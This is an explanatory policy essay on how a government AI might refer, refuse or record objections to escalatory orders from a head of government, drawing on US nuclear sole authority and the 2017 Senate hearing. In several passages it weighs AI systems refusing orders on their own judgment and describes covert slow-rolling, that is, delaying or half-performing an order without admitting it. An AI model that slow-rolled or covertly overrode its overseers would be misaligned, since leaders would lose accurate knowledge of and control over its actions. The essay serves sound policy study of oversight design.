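# Escalation Paths for Government AI When the Head of Government Gives the Escalatory Order

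## Why does referring an order upward fail when it comes from the top?

A government AI is an AI system that a state uses for military, intelligence or other official work, whoever built it. Such systems already play a part in the use of force. According to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, the US company Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly involved in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting during US military action against Iran. As states hand more of this work to AI, somebody has to decide how a system should respond to an order that looks illegal or dangerous. The decision matters most for escalatory orders, which start, widen or intensify the use of force, because their effects may be irreversible.

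The system could obey or refuse. A milder option is a referral, in which the system pauses, explains what is wrong, and sends the order to a human with authority to decide. An escalation path is the fixed sequence of people or bodies to whom a referral goes.

"Escalate" has two meanings here. In companies, people escalate a problem when they hand it to someone more senior. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, a proposal for policing government AI contracts at Google, includes a review body that can "escalate to Alphabet's Board". Soldiers and diplomats use the same verb for making a war bigger, as Forethought does in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) when it imagines a president who "attempts to escalate conflict with a foreign power". Both meanings can apply to the same case, since an AI might refer an order upward to stop a conflict from growing. From here on, "escalation" means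 the growth of a conflict, except in the phrase "escalation path", which means a route for referring a problem upward.

### The appeal of asking a human

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to the humans they serve and have no built-in legal limits. Such obedience worries people because the threat of prison can deter a human henchman but not software. If AI henchmen also replace officials who might have objected, nobody is left to refuse the order.

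The simplest problem with refusal is that an AI can refuse by mistake. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than forty scholars at Cambridge, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allied troops who rely on it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that autonomous military systems should sometimes refuse orders even when a military leader insists that the orders are legal, but concedes that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments.

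Governments also dislike vetoes they do not control. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive that he would not let any company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses. Breaking Defense reported that his spokesperson, Sean Parnell, took the same position publicly. That dispute was over a company's usage policies, which differ from a model's objection to a particular order, but a defense department that rejects such policies seems unlikely to welcome a model's objections.

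Referral seems to avoid these problems because a human keeps the decision and the AI needs no veto. If the AI has read the situation correctly, someone with authority now knows, and if it has misread it, the harm is a delay while someone overrules it. Referral also fits what diplomats have called for at both the UN talks on conventional weapons and the international REAIM meetings on military AI, which is human judgment in the use of weapons.

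Referring an order upward can fail no matter who gave it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that some AI agents take over so much of the initiative and interpretation that the human's judgment becomes ineffectual (the "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A referral depends on the AI noticing that something is wrong and describing it fairly. The human then rules on the AI's account, which may leave out whatever mattered most.

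### A chain of four posts

A government AI that helps plan air strikes might have four people above it: an operator, the commander whose forces will fly the mission, the defense minister, and the head of government, who directs the executive branch (in the United States, the president). These four form a chain of command, the line of people through whom binding orders pass. Under the referral rule, a doubtful order goes to the post above the one that gave it.

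If the operator adds a power station to the target list and the system detects that a hospital depends on it, the commander can settle the matter. If the commander gave the instruction, the minister can settle it, and if the minister gave it, the head of government can. The rule refers each order to the post above the one that gave it, so it fails when the head of government gives the order, because there is no higher post.

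Whether referral works depends on where the order started, which may not be where the AI received it. A head of government's order will usually reach the AI through an operator. The AI refers it to the commander, who confirms it because it came from the minister, who confirms it because it came from the head of government, who never doubted it. One of these people might catch an error such as a garbled coordinate, but the commander and the minister have confirmed only that their superior wants the order carried out.

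Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* chapter, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, one of the large headquarters that conduct US operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior military adviser, is not in that chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Chairman may transmit orders between the secretary and the commanders. Under the statute, the Chairman has no command authority over the combatant commands, even when assigned to oversee them. The Chairman belongs instead to a chain of communication, made up of people who pass along information and advice about an order but have no power to give or block it. An AI that referred a presidential order to the Chairman would therefore reach someone who was well informed but had no authority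 to decide anything.

The same provision opens with the words "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so the president can also reroute the chain of command and any escalation path that follows it. The president needs nobody's agreement to order the use of nuclear weapons.

The obvious place to send a doubt about the fourth post is back to the head of government. That can help, because people misspeak and messages get corrupted, but a leader who meant the order will repeat it.

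An AI that takes its doubts about a leader's order down the chain of command takes them to people the leader can dismiss. In a January 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), the president claimed "sole and exclusive authority over the executive branch", including the management of its workforce. He also complained that only 41 percent of civil service supervisors felt confident that they could remove an employee for insubordination or serious misconduct, so firing career officials is evidently harder in practice than his claim suggests. But stronger job protection would not solve the problem, because even a defense secretary whom nobody could fire would have no authority to overrule the president.

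The remaining option inside the executive is to ask its lawyers. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, points out that the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, a power presidents usually delegate to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025) makes the opinions of the president and the attorney general, who is under the president's supervision, "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". The order takes its definition of "employees" from civil service law, so it is poor evidence about uniformed officers. A government AI that asks these lawyers whether a presidential order is legal may get the president's own answer. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI that would,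 in some circumstances, refuse to follow such an interpretation.

If designers don't specify where the system should refer an order from the head of government, it will still do something when the order arrives. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, those robots carry out illegal orders.

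### Three kinds of bad order

So far, "doubtful" has covered orders that have little in common. A leader can give an order that is unlawful, one that is lawful but reckless, or one while incapacitated. The remedies differ because different people would have to correct each kind of order.

The standard is clearest for unlawful orders. In a dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. United States*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president who orders Seal Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The Lawfare article notes that members of the military would have a legal duty to refuse, whatever immunity the president might have. The order would be manifestly unlawful, meaning so plainly illegal that a subordinate must refuse it. O'Keefe and colleagues write that soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander in chief, but that the extent of a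 civil servant's right to refuse is unclear.

An objector to an unlawful order can point to a rule that the leader cannot waive at will, but has no one independent to apply it in time. Courts normally apply such rules, yet many legal rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law instead might reach what O'Keefe and colleagues call "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them.

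An incapacitated leader, whether drunk, sedated, concussed or delusional, may give an order that the same leader could lawfully have given the day before. Reading the order more closely will not expose the problem, and neither will checking that it is genuine, since an incapacitated president is still the president. Somebody has to make a finding about the leader's condition so that somebody else can take over, and aides and doctors are much better placed to make that finding than a system that sees only the text of an order. Once the law has moved the leader's powers to a deputy, the system can refer orders upward again.

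A sober, well-briefed leader might order a strike on a legitimate military target in a war that the legislature has authorized, even though every adviser warns that the strike will probably bring in a nuclear-armed neighbor. The leader has broken no rule and is not ill, so neither a court nor a doctor would have grounds to intervene. The advisers object to the leader's judgment, but civilian control, the principle that elected or appointed civilians rather than officers decide on the use of force, gives that judgment to the leader. The leader may even be right, perhaps because of a secret negotiation unknown to the advisers.

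This is the hardest of the three, and building AI to follow the law does not help with it. The main argument for that approach in the Lawfare proceedings is that democratically enacted laws are a far more legitimate limit on AI than moral principles from outside the law. Anyone who accepts that argument also accepts that the AI has no ground for stopping a lawful order, however rash. An AI that blocked lawful orders because they were imprudent would be making foreign policy. Forethought describes the result of relying on the law in a different setting, where an AI company's system follows any legal instruction, including ones that are "unethical but not illegal".

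Real orders will not always fit into one class. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and the Lawfare proceedings cite a German position that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. Whether a reckless strike is also unlawful may therefore depend on disputed estimates. A sufficiently strange order may also be the first sign that the leader is unwell.

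### Four possible answers

If an escalation path cannot usefully end at the head of government, the AI needs another instruction for that case. There are four main options.

The AI could carry out the order and record its objection for others to read. British officials already do something similar with spending. An accounting officer, the official who answers for a department's spending, first tries to resolve any concern with the minister. If the minister wants to go ahead with a plan that fails the official standards, the officer should ask for a formal written direction, under guidance from the Northern Ireland Department of Finance (2026). In the UK government's version, according to the Institute for Government, the department must report the direction to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who informs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

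According to Civil Service World, the decision rests with a minister because only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money. The minister's direction then protects the official before a parliamentary committee, much as a legal safe harbor shields people from punishment if they follow a set procedure. For AI, Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government use, which would count as federal records.

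The AI could decline openly, saying that it will not carry out the order and why, and take no further step. This leaves humans free to act by other means. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether a military robot should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful, or even one that appears immoral. Declining openly rules out slow-rolling, which is delaying or half-performing an order without admitting it, because slow-rolling keeps a leader from knowing what their forces are actually doing.

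The AI could refer the order to a person or body outside the executive that is legally entitled to receive the referral and act on it. Forethought suggests automatic flagging to "something like FISA courts or Congressional committees" (the FISA court rules in secret on US surveillance for foreign intelligence). That proposal covers suspicious behavior by AI, so it would have to be widened to include a leader's order. Its designers would also have to decide whether the AI holds the order until it gets a reply. Sending a report to a committee doesn't stop the order, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* raises the possibility of a court that could veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons.

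Or the law could require a second person's consent in advance. Forethought also sketches this option, in which orders to a large, coordinated group of autonomous weapons would take effect only after several people had approved them, and a larger change in strategic objectives could require more people. The AI would then only have to check for approvals, not judge the order. Wise orders would need consent as well as reckless ones. Someone would also need the power to refuse the head of government that consent, and the operator, the commander and the defense minister in the chain of four do not have it.

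## How does a US president order a nuclear strike?

A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. Military leaders may give advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither they nor Congress can overrule the order.

### How the president came to hold this power

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on generals. President Harry Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, drafted it, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it. Truman never approved it in writing, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history of the policy's first years.

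Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country. They had dropped that commitment by 1948. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee came to Washington in 1950 to ask for a written promise of consultation, President Truman refused.

On August 10, 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. The Army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

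Congress then gave custody of the weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. This gave Truman control in practice, since the military couldn't get the bombs without his direction, but the Act didn't specify who could order their use. In May 1948, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall was still asking who had that authority. One possibility he listed was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might act on their own initiative.

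That July, Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. In September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required" but gave him no standard for making it. The council declined to settle in advance whether or when the United States would use atomic weapons, because it thought nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war.

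The legal basis is weaker than presidents have sometimes claimed. In November 1950 the Truman White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb. *The President and the Bomb* calls this incorrect, since no statute regulated the matter. The usual argument today, made by the Congressional Research Service among others, is that sole authority is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, but that argument appeared only after the policy was in place. *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study by Mackenzie Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that the power comes largely from policy tradition, with the Constitution as its usual legal support. John F. Kennedy seems to have agreed. In 1962 he told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for a president to have the decision, and that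 "history had given him this power".

A president could therefore change the policy, though few would want to limit themselves. Congress would find this harder, because any bill to restrict first use (using nuclear weapons before an enemy does) would conflict with the constitutional claim.

Later administrations have kept the policy. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy, so new guidance may soon replace the 2024 version. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) reports that the aim is to give the president more options in regional conflicts, which does not suggest a plan to share the decision.

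### What each person checks

In Knight-Boyle's terms, the process can start with either the military "waking up the president" with news of an attack or the president "waking up the military" with an unexpected order. The later steps are much the same in both cases.

Some of the checking happens long before either call. Each president issues or inherits guidance on what nuclear strikes should achieve. Planners turn it into a set of strike options. Strategic Command, the Omaha headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, keeps these options up to date. Lawyers review them against the law of armed conflict. They can assess the targets and the likely harm, but they can't know in what circumstances a president will choose an option, or why.

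If another country launches missiles, infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once. Warning teams at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then have to decide whether the attack is real. The Congressional Research Service explains that they look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor that works on different physical principles, usually ground radar. If they are confident enough, the president joins an emergency conference. If the president starts the process instead, the teams have no warning to confirm.

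The defense secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commander of Strategic Command would normally join the conference, explain the situation and set out the options. Once the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". General Mark Milley, then the Chairman, told Congress in 2021 that his role there was to help authenticate the order and to make sure the president was "fully informed". The conference is when somebody is most likely to tell the president that a strike is a bad idea. The president does not have to ask for that opinion or follow it, and some of the advisers may be out of reach in an emergency.

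The president then chooses from a "black book" of prepared options, kept in a briefcase called the "football" that a military aide always carries nearby. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, so planners cut them down to something a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also ask for an option that isn't in the book. Planners can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long in a crisis.

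To give the order, the president has to prove his identity to the command center (probably the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon) using a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". People often call such codes "the nuclear codes", but they don't unlock any weapons.

The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for the chosen option. Officers at the command center turn the order into an encrypted launch message and broadcast it to the crews. This could all take about a minute. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons, but no reason for the strike.

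The crews open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Land-based missiles belong to squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers, and a crew "votes" to launch when both officers turn their keys together. Two votes are enough to launch all 50 missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

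Almost all of these checks establish that an order is genuine, and none requires anyone to conclude that it is wise. Knight-Boyle describes legality as a partial exception. The commander of Strategic Command and the senior officers at the command center would know enough about the situation to question an unlawful order, and they have a legal duty to refuse one. A missile crew in an underground bunker has almost no context, so it has to trust that those officers did their jobs.

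Current US policy keeps humans in these steps, but a government AI that took over the crews' work would be no better able than they are to judge the order. It could compare the codes perfectly and still have no information about whether the strike was a response to an attack or a president's whim. If designers wanted an AI to refer a doubtful nuclear order to someone, they would have to place it much earlier in the process, with access to the warning data and the president's discussion with advisers.

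### How much time the president has

A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might take half that. If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, everything from detection to launch has to fit into that time.

Some steps take several minutes, and the president can't shorten them. Ground radar might detect a land-based missile about ten minutes after its launch. Sending the launch message takes about a minute, and the fastest missile crews need about two more to fire. That leaves about 17 of the 30 minutes, during which aides have to reach the president, connect the call, brief him on the attack and the options, and confirm his identity. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in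 his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". A president could save time by acting on the satellite warning alone, but would be more likely to respond to a false alarm.

The deadline applies only to launching before the attack lands. It matters most for the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an enemy could destroy. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so the president could wait. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, Erin Dumbacher calls this the option to "ride out" an attack. Waiting would mean accepting nuclear explosions on US soil, but it would remove the danger of starting a war over a false alarm. The Department of Defense also says that a credible US response does not depend on launching under attack. Critics such as former defense secretary William Perry reply that the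 system still pushes a president toward a quick launch, because the land-based missiles are on high alert and waiting would mean losing them.

A president considering first use would not face the same time limit, and the decision could take days. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president might consider it during a regional war that was going badly or in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The same crews would receive the same launch message and could fire just as fast, but people near the top would have time to slow the decision. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to ask for a strike, he would want to know what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. Kehler thinks it very unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war on impulse,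 and he may well be right. But that depends on officers choosing to ask questions, and an impatient president could refuse to answer them.

The usual defense of sole authority is that a president under attack has no time to consult anyone. Even people who want to change the system mostly accept this argument for retaliation. But it doesn't justify sole authority over first use when there is plenty of time, which has to be defended on other grounds, such as civilian control or the flexibility that allies expect from the United States. However, a president who believes an enemy is about to launch may feel as rushed as one whose radar already shows missiles, even though an order at that moment would still be first use.

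Whether an AI can refer its objection to an outside body depends just as much on time. No such body could hear the objection, understand it and rule on it within a few minutes. But if the president has been weighing a first strike for three days, there is time for a referral. If nobody is available to hear the objection then, it is because the system's designers chose not to provide anyone.

### The always/never dilemma

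In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) explained why the system works this way. Nuclear weapons must *always* work when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy might hope to disarm the United States by striking first. They must also *never* go off by accident or without authorization. Measures that help with one requirement often make the other harder to meet, a problem Feaver calls the always/never dilemma.

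Some presidents gave military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States, and by 1959 certain commanders could respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to contact him. This meant an enemy couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. But national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson cut back these permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

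Engineers also worked to prevent accidental or unauthorized use. They fitted warheads with sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has experienced the conditions of a real attack, such as the expected spin and changes in altitude. Coded locks called permissive action links, in use since the 1960s, make a weapon useless to a thief or rogue officer who lacks the code. Two-person rules stop any crew member from launching alone.

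None of this protects against a bad order from the president. "Never" covers accidents and unauthorized use, and a launch the president orders is authorized by definition. The codes that open the locks go out with his order, and the second officer in a missile crew is a check only on the first officer. Dumbacher points out that past reforms dealt with rogue commanders and mistakes in the field, whereas today's reformers worry about an unwise first strike. A launch does not require the defense secretary's agreement, though many people believe it does, according to The President and the Bomb. A 1952 procedure sent the president's order through the defense secretary but gave him no veto.

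Under a two-person rule at the top, a second official would have to approve every launch. Knight-Boyle argues that the United States might then be unable to respond to an attack because that official was dead, out of contact or in disagreement with the president. This objection is strong for retaliation but much weaker for first use in a slow-moving crisis, when there would be time to find a deputy or settle a disagreement. Feaver is wary of either kind of reform and warns that a rule that left the arsenal unusable in a conventional war could make nuclear war more likely. He prefers changes that give the president and his advisers more time to think. More time would help a president who had misread a radar warning, but it would do less to stop one who still wanted a reckless strike after thinking it over.

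### Public opinion

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike made 61 percent of Americans somewhat or very uncomfortable in a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs ran with Carnegie Corporation of New York. Lama El Baz reported the results in August 2023 in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority*. Joe Biden was president at the time, and 73 percent of Republicans were uncomfortable, compared with 48 percent of Democrats. El Baz suggests that the two parties might swap places under a Republican president, so some of the unease is probably about the person in office.

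Later polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether the 61 percent figure has changed. An AP-NORC (2026) poll in February found that 59 percent of Americans had little or no trust in Donald Trump to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons. In a YouGov poll from his second term, 42 percent wanted any use to require congressional approval. That rule is stricter than what most reformers propose because it would also cover retaliation.

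Truman kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself because he did not trust the military with it. In the 2023 poll, 77 percent of Americans thought military leaders should have a great deal or a fair amount of influence over nuclear weapons policy, and 71 percent thought the president should.

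## Can officers refuse a president's nuclear order?

US officers have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order, even if it comes from the president and calls for a nuclear strike. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so no commander has had to decide whether to refuse. The best public evidence of what might happen is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the official transcript of a hearing on November 14, 2017.

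### The 2017 hearing

The committee's Republican chairman, Bob Corker, said he was responding to questions from members of both parties about the president's powers over war, nuclear weapons and international agreements. Neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met to discuss nuclear launch authority since 1976. Donald Trump had recently threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and the senior Democrat, Ben Cardin, said voters kept asking him whether a president could order a nuclear attack without controls. Chris Murphy, another Democrat, said he and his colleagues feared that the president was unstable enough to order a strike "wildly out of step with U.S. national security interests".

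The committee heard from General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013; Peter Feaver, a political scientist; and Brian McKeon, a lawyer who had been acting undersecretary of defense for policy under Barack Obama.

Kehler said the military "does not blindly follow orders". An order has to come from someone with command authority and comply with the law of armed conflict. Officers must obey an order that meets both conditions, question one that they doubt does, and refuse one that turns out to be illegal. Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed the commander in chief if he had believed that a nuclear first strike was disproportionate. Kehler said yes, and agreed that he would have had to make his own judgment even if the White House had told him the strike was legal. Civilian officials have less independence, because a 2025 executive order requires them to treat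 the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general as controlling.

Feaver thought a lot would depend on who called whom, a distinction that Knight-Boyle also uses. If the military had woken the president to report an attack, Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever he ordered, because voters had chosen him to make that decision. If the president instead woke the military, perhaps "in an extreme funk", and demanded a strike, he would need many people to cooperate. Feaver expected them to ask why he wanted it, and their questions to slow the process down.

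### What happens after a commander objects

Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican, asked Kehler about a launch order that arrived without the usual consultation when no attack was imminent. Kehler did not agree that skipping the consultation would make the order illegal. He said he would have had to find out whether it was legal, and that he would have responded, "I have a question about this" and "I am not ready to proceed."

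Johnson asked what would happen then. Kehler replied, "As I say, I do not know exactly." He said the scenarios were all hypothetical and that this was "the human factor in our system".

A commander who objects to a president's nuclear order can pause and explain the objection, as a government AI might under a referral rule, but nobody independent of the president is there to rule on it. If the president repeats the order, the commander has to obey or refuse outright.

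McKeon was the only witness to say what a president might do about a refusal. He said the president would probably start by telling the defense secretary to order the commander to proceed. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander", though by then the country would have "a real constitutional crisis". The commander's job requires Senate confirmation, but a deputy could presumably fill in long enough to pass on an order. Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee only that he had always assumed senior leaders could resolve such disputes, and that the chain of command would apply.

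Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who had asked for the hearing, did not want to rely on the generals. He said the president had hired most of the people who were supposed to resist him, and they would not hold out if he insisted. McKeon had more faith in them. He recalled a commander who, in a matter unrelated to nuclear weapons, foresaw a legally doubtful order and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months before it could arrive. But that commander had months to prepare, and he was asking for advice rather than defying a president who had already decided.

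*Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that a few days after the hearing, General John Hyten, then the head of Strategic Command, said he expected the military to answer an illegal order by finding lawful options to offer the president instead. This seems more plausible than a standoff. It also means that a president determined to use nuclear weapons would still get a strike, though it might be smaller or have a different target.

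### When an order is illegal

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for the US armed forces, makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out the rules for military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. Anyone who disobeys does so at their own risk, and a military judge decides afterward whether the order was lawful. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one that directs a crime.

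People who obey have more legal protection than people who refuse. They can generally defend themselves by saying they were following orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Senator Marco Rubio gave the standard example of an order to go into a village and kill all the civilians. A soldier who obeyed that order could not escape blame. But if the illegality is arguable, obeying is much safer for the officer than refusing.

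Kehler said that nuclear orders have to pass the same legal tests as any other use of force:

- **Military necessity** allows only the force needed to defeat the enemy, and only by means that the law of war permits.
- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct their strikes at fighters and military targets, and not at civilians.
- **Proportionality** forbids a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

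As Kehler described the US position, nuclear weapons are not inherently illegal but can be used illegally. Destroying a city for revenge, with no military target in it, would be easy to call manifestly unlawful. It would be much harder to say that about a strike on a remote missile base, even if the strike would probably start a nuclear war.

Senator Todd Young asked how sure an officer would have to be that an order was illegal before refusing it, and whether an order was illegal only if no reasonable person could think it necessary or proportionate. McKeon did not know of any strict standard, partly because such a case would rarely reach a court. Kehler could not immediately give one either. He said that everyone in uniform is trained in the law of armed conflict, but Young wanted to know whether they practiced applying it to complicated situations.

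In *A Nuclear Reckoning*, a critique of the hearing, Bell (2017) argues that judgments about necessity and proportionality are likely to be subjective, and that Washington has plenty of lawyers who could build a case for whatever a president wanted. The commander would have lawyers too. But if both sides have a respectable legal argument, the order is not manifestly unlawful, and a commander who refuses it takes a large personal risk.

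After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing for cases from the past 50 years in which American officers had refused unlawful orders. Kehler replied that he didn't personally know of any case in which someone had intentionally given officers an unlawful order. He did know of many cases in which people had raised and resolved legal problems before anyone issued the order. That record supports his view that the lawyers do useful work, but it is only weak evidence of what officers would do if a president ignored the lawyers.

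### Strike options that lawyers have already approved

Advance legal review of the president's strike options makes an illegal strike less likely. It also makes it harder for a commander to refuse on legal grounds, because the president will probably choose an option that the commander's own lawyers have approved.

Suppose they have approved an option for destroying several North Korean missile bases. They can confirm in advance that the bases are military targets and estimate how many civilians would die. To decide whether those deaths would be excessive, they have to assume something about the situation, perhaps that North Korea is preparing to launch. A president then chooses the option when North Korea has only tested a missile.

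The targets and the likely death toll are the same as before. To refuse, the commander would have to argue that the strike is no longer necessary, or that its military advantage is now too small to justify the deaths. The president might answer that secret intelligence points to an attack, or that waiting until the missiles were ready would be too dangerous. They would then be arguing about whether the threat was imminent, a question McKeon called "very fact-specific". The president could also point out that Strategic Command had already found the strike lawful.

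Booker asked whether there would be any new legal review if a president picked a prepared option. Kehler wrote that further legal discussion would be appropriate if the situation were "completely different" from those the planners had considered. That's a high bar, since a real crisis would probably resemble one of the planners' scenarios in some ways. A president who improvised an unusual strike would be more likely to face a legal objection than one who chose a standard option for a terrible reason.

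A government AI that checked nuclear orders for legality would have the same difficulty. If it accepted the earlier legal review, it would approve almost any of the preplanned strike options.

Reif notes that some senators worried most about an order that was legal but unwise. None of the witnesses offered a way to stop such an order. Kehler could advise against it, but he would have to carry it out once he was satisfied that it was legal.

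### Whether the president needs approval from Congress

McKeon's argument gives officers a broader reason to refuse first use. He said the president is the only person *within the executive branch* who can order a nuclear strike, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Without asking Congress, a president can respond to a sudden attack or preempt an imminent one, but cannot start a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, because a direct conflict with any of them would be "war in the constitutional sense".

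McKeon found support in a 2011 opinion on the bombing of Libya from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office tends to take a generous view of presidential power, but it accepted that long and substantial military engagements involving serious risk to US forces could require approval from Congress. The Joint Staff had recently told members of the House that destroying North Korea's entire nuclear program would take a ground invasion, so McKeon thought a war there would clearly qualify. North Korea's mere possession of a nuclear weapon would not count as an imminent attack. If Congress had said nothing, he argued, a president should treat its silence as a refusal.

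On this view, an unprovoked nuclear first strike could be illegal even if it hit only military targets and killed few civilians. Kehler agreed that officers would consider whether the operation had legal authority. But he said Congress should "hammer out" disputes over the extent of presidential power and then give the military the answer.

Congress has not settled the matter, and there are also arguments for the president's authority. Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officers might conclude that the president's powers as commander in chief were enough. He added that the UN resolutions authorizing the Korean War might still provide a legal basis for action, because the war ended in an armistice. Feaver is not a lawyer, and he suggested that the committee consult lawyers. A general under pressure from the president to act quickly would find it hard to resolve a constitutional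 dispute that presidents and Congress have been having for decades.

### Why the witnesses were wary of new laws

Senator Tom Udall asked whether a second person, such as the vice president, should have to approve a first strike. According to Reif, all three witnesses opposed the idea. McKeon said "hard cases make bad law" and that Congress would set a bad precedent by changing the system out of distrust for one president. He still wanted Congress to assert its power to authorize wars. Kehler doubted anyone could foresee every situation in which a limit might apply. He feared that new limits would weaken deterrence, worry allies who depend on US protection, and leave the nuclear crews confused or even paralyzed at a critical moment.

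Feaver warned that changes to nuclear command often have unexpected side effects. But he was more open to reform than the other two, and thought Congress could examine proposals that left retaliation alone and, when there was plenty of time, added steps to confirm that an order was legal.

Some senators thought even the witnesses' reassurances were risky. Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. James Risch said that in a real crisis the president would decide quickly, without involving lawyers. Corker replied that this was the reason for the hearing.

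Kehler's position contains a tension. If officers can really stop a president, the arsenal is already less certain to work than a strict view of deterrence requires, and if they can't, the public has less reason to feel reassured. Separate rules for retaliation and first use would remove some of the tension, but Kehler and McKeon did not want Congress to write them.

Feaver put great weight on human judgment. He said that a launch system with no people in it had been possible for decades, but every generation of leaders had thought building one would be foolhardy. People had caught the false alarms of the Cold War, and he was relying on the people in the launch system to question a president who called in a rage.

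### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to join a missile crew. Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering said he did, because he was a human being. In 1975 a board of inquiry recommended discharging him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and his Air Force career ended. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum wrote about the case in *Harper's* in 1978.

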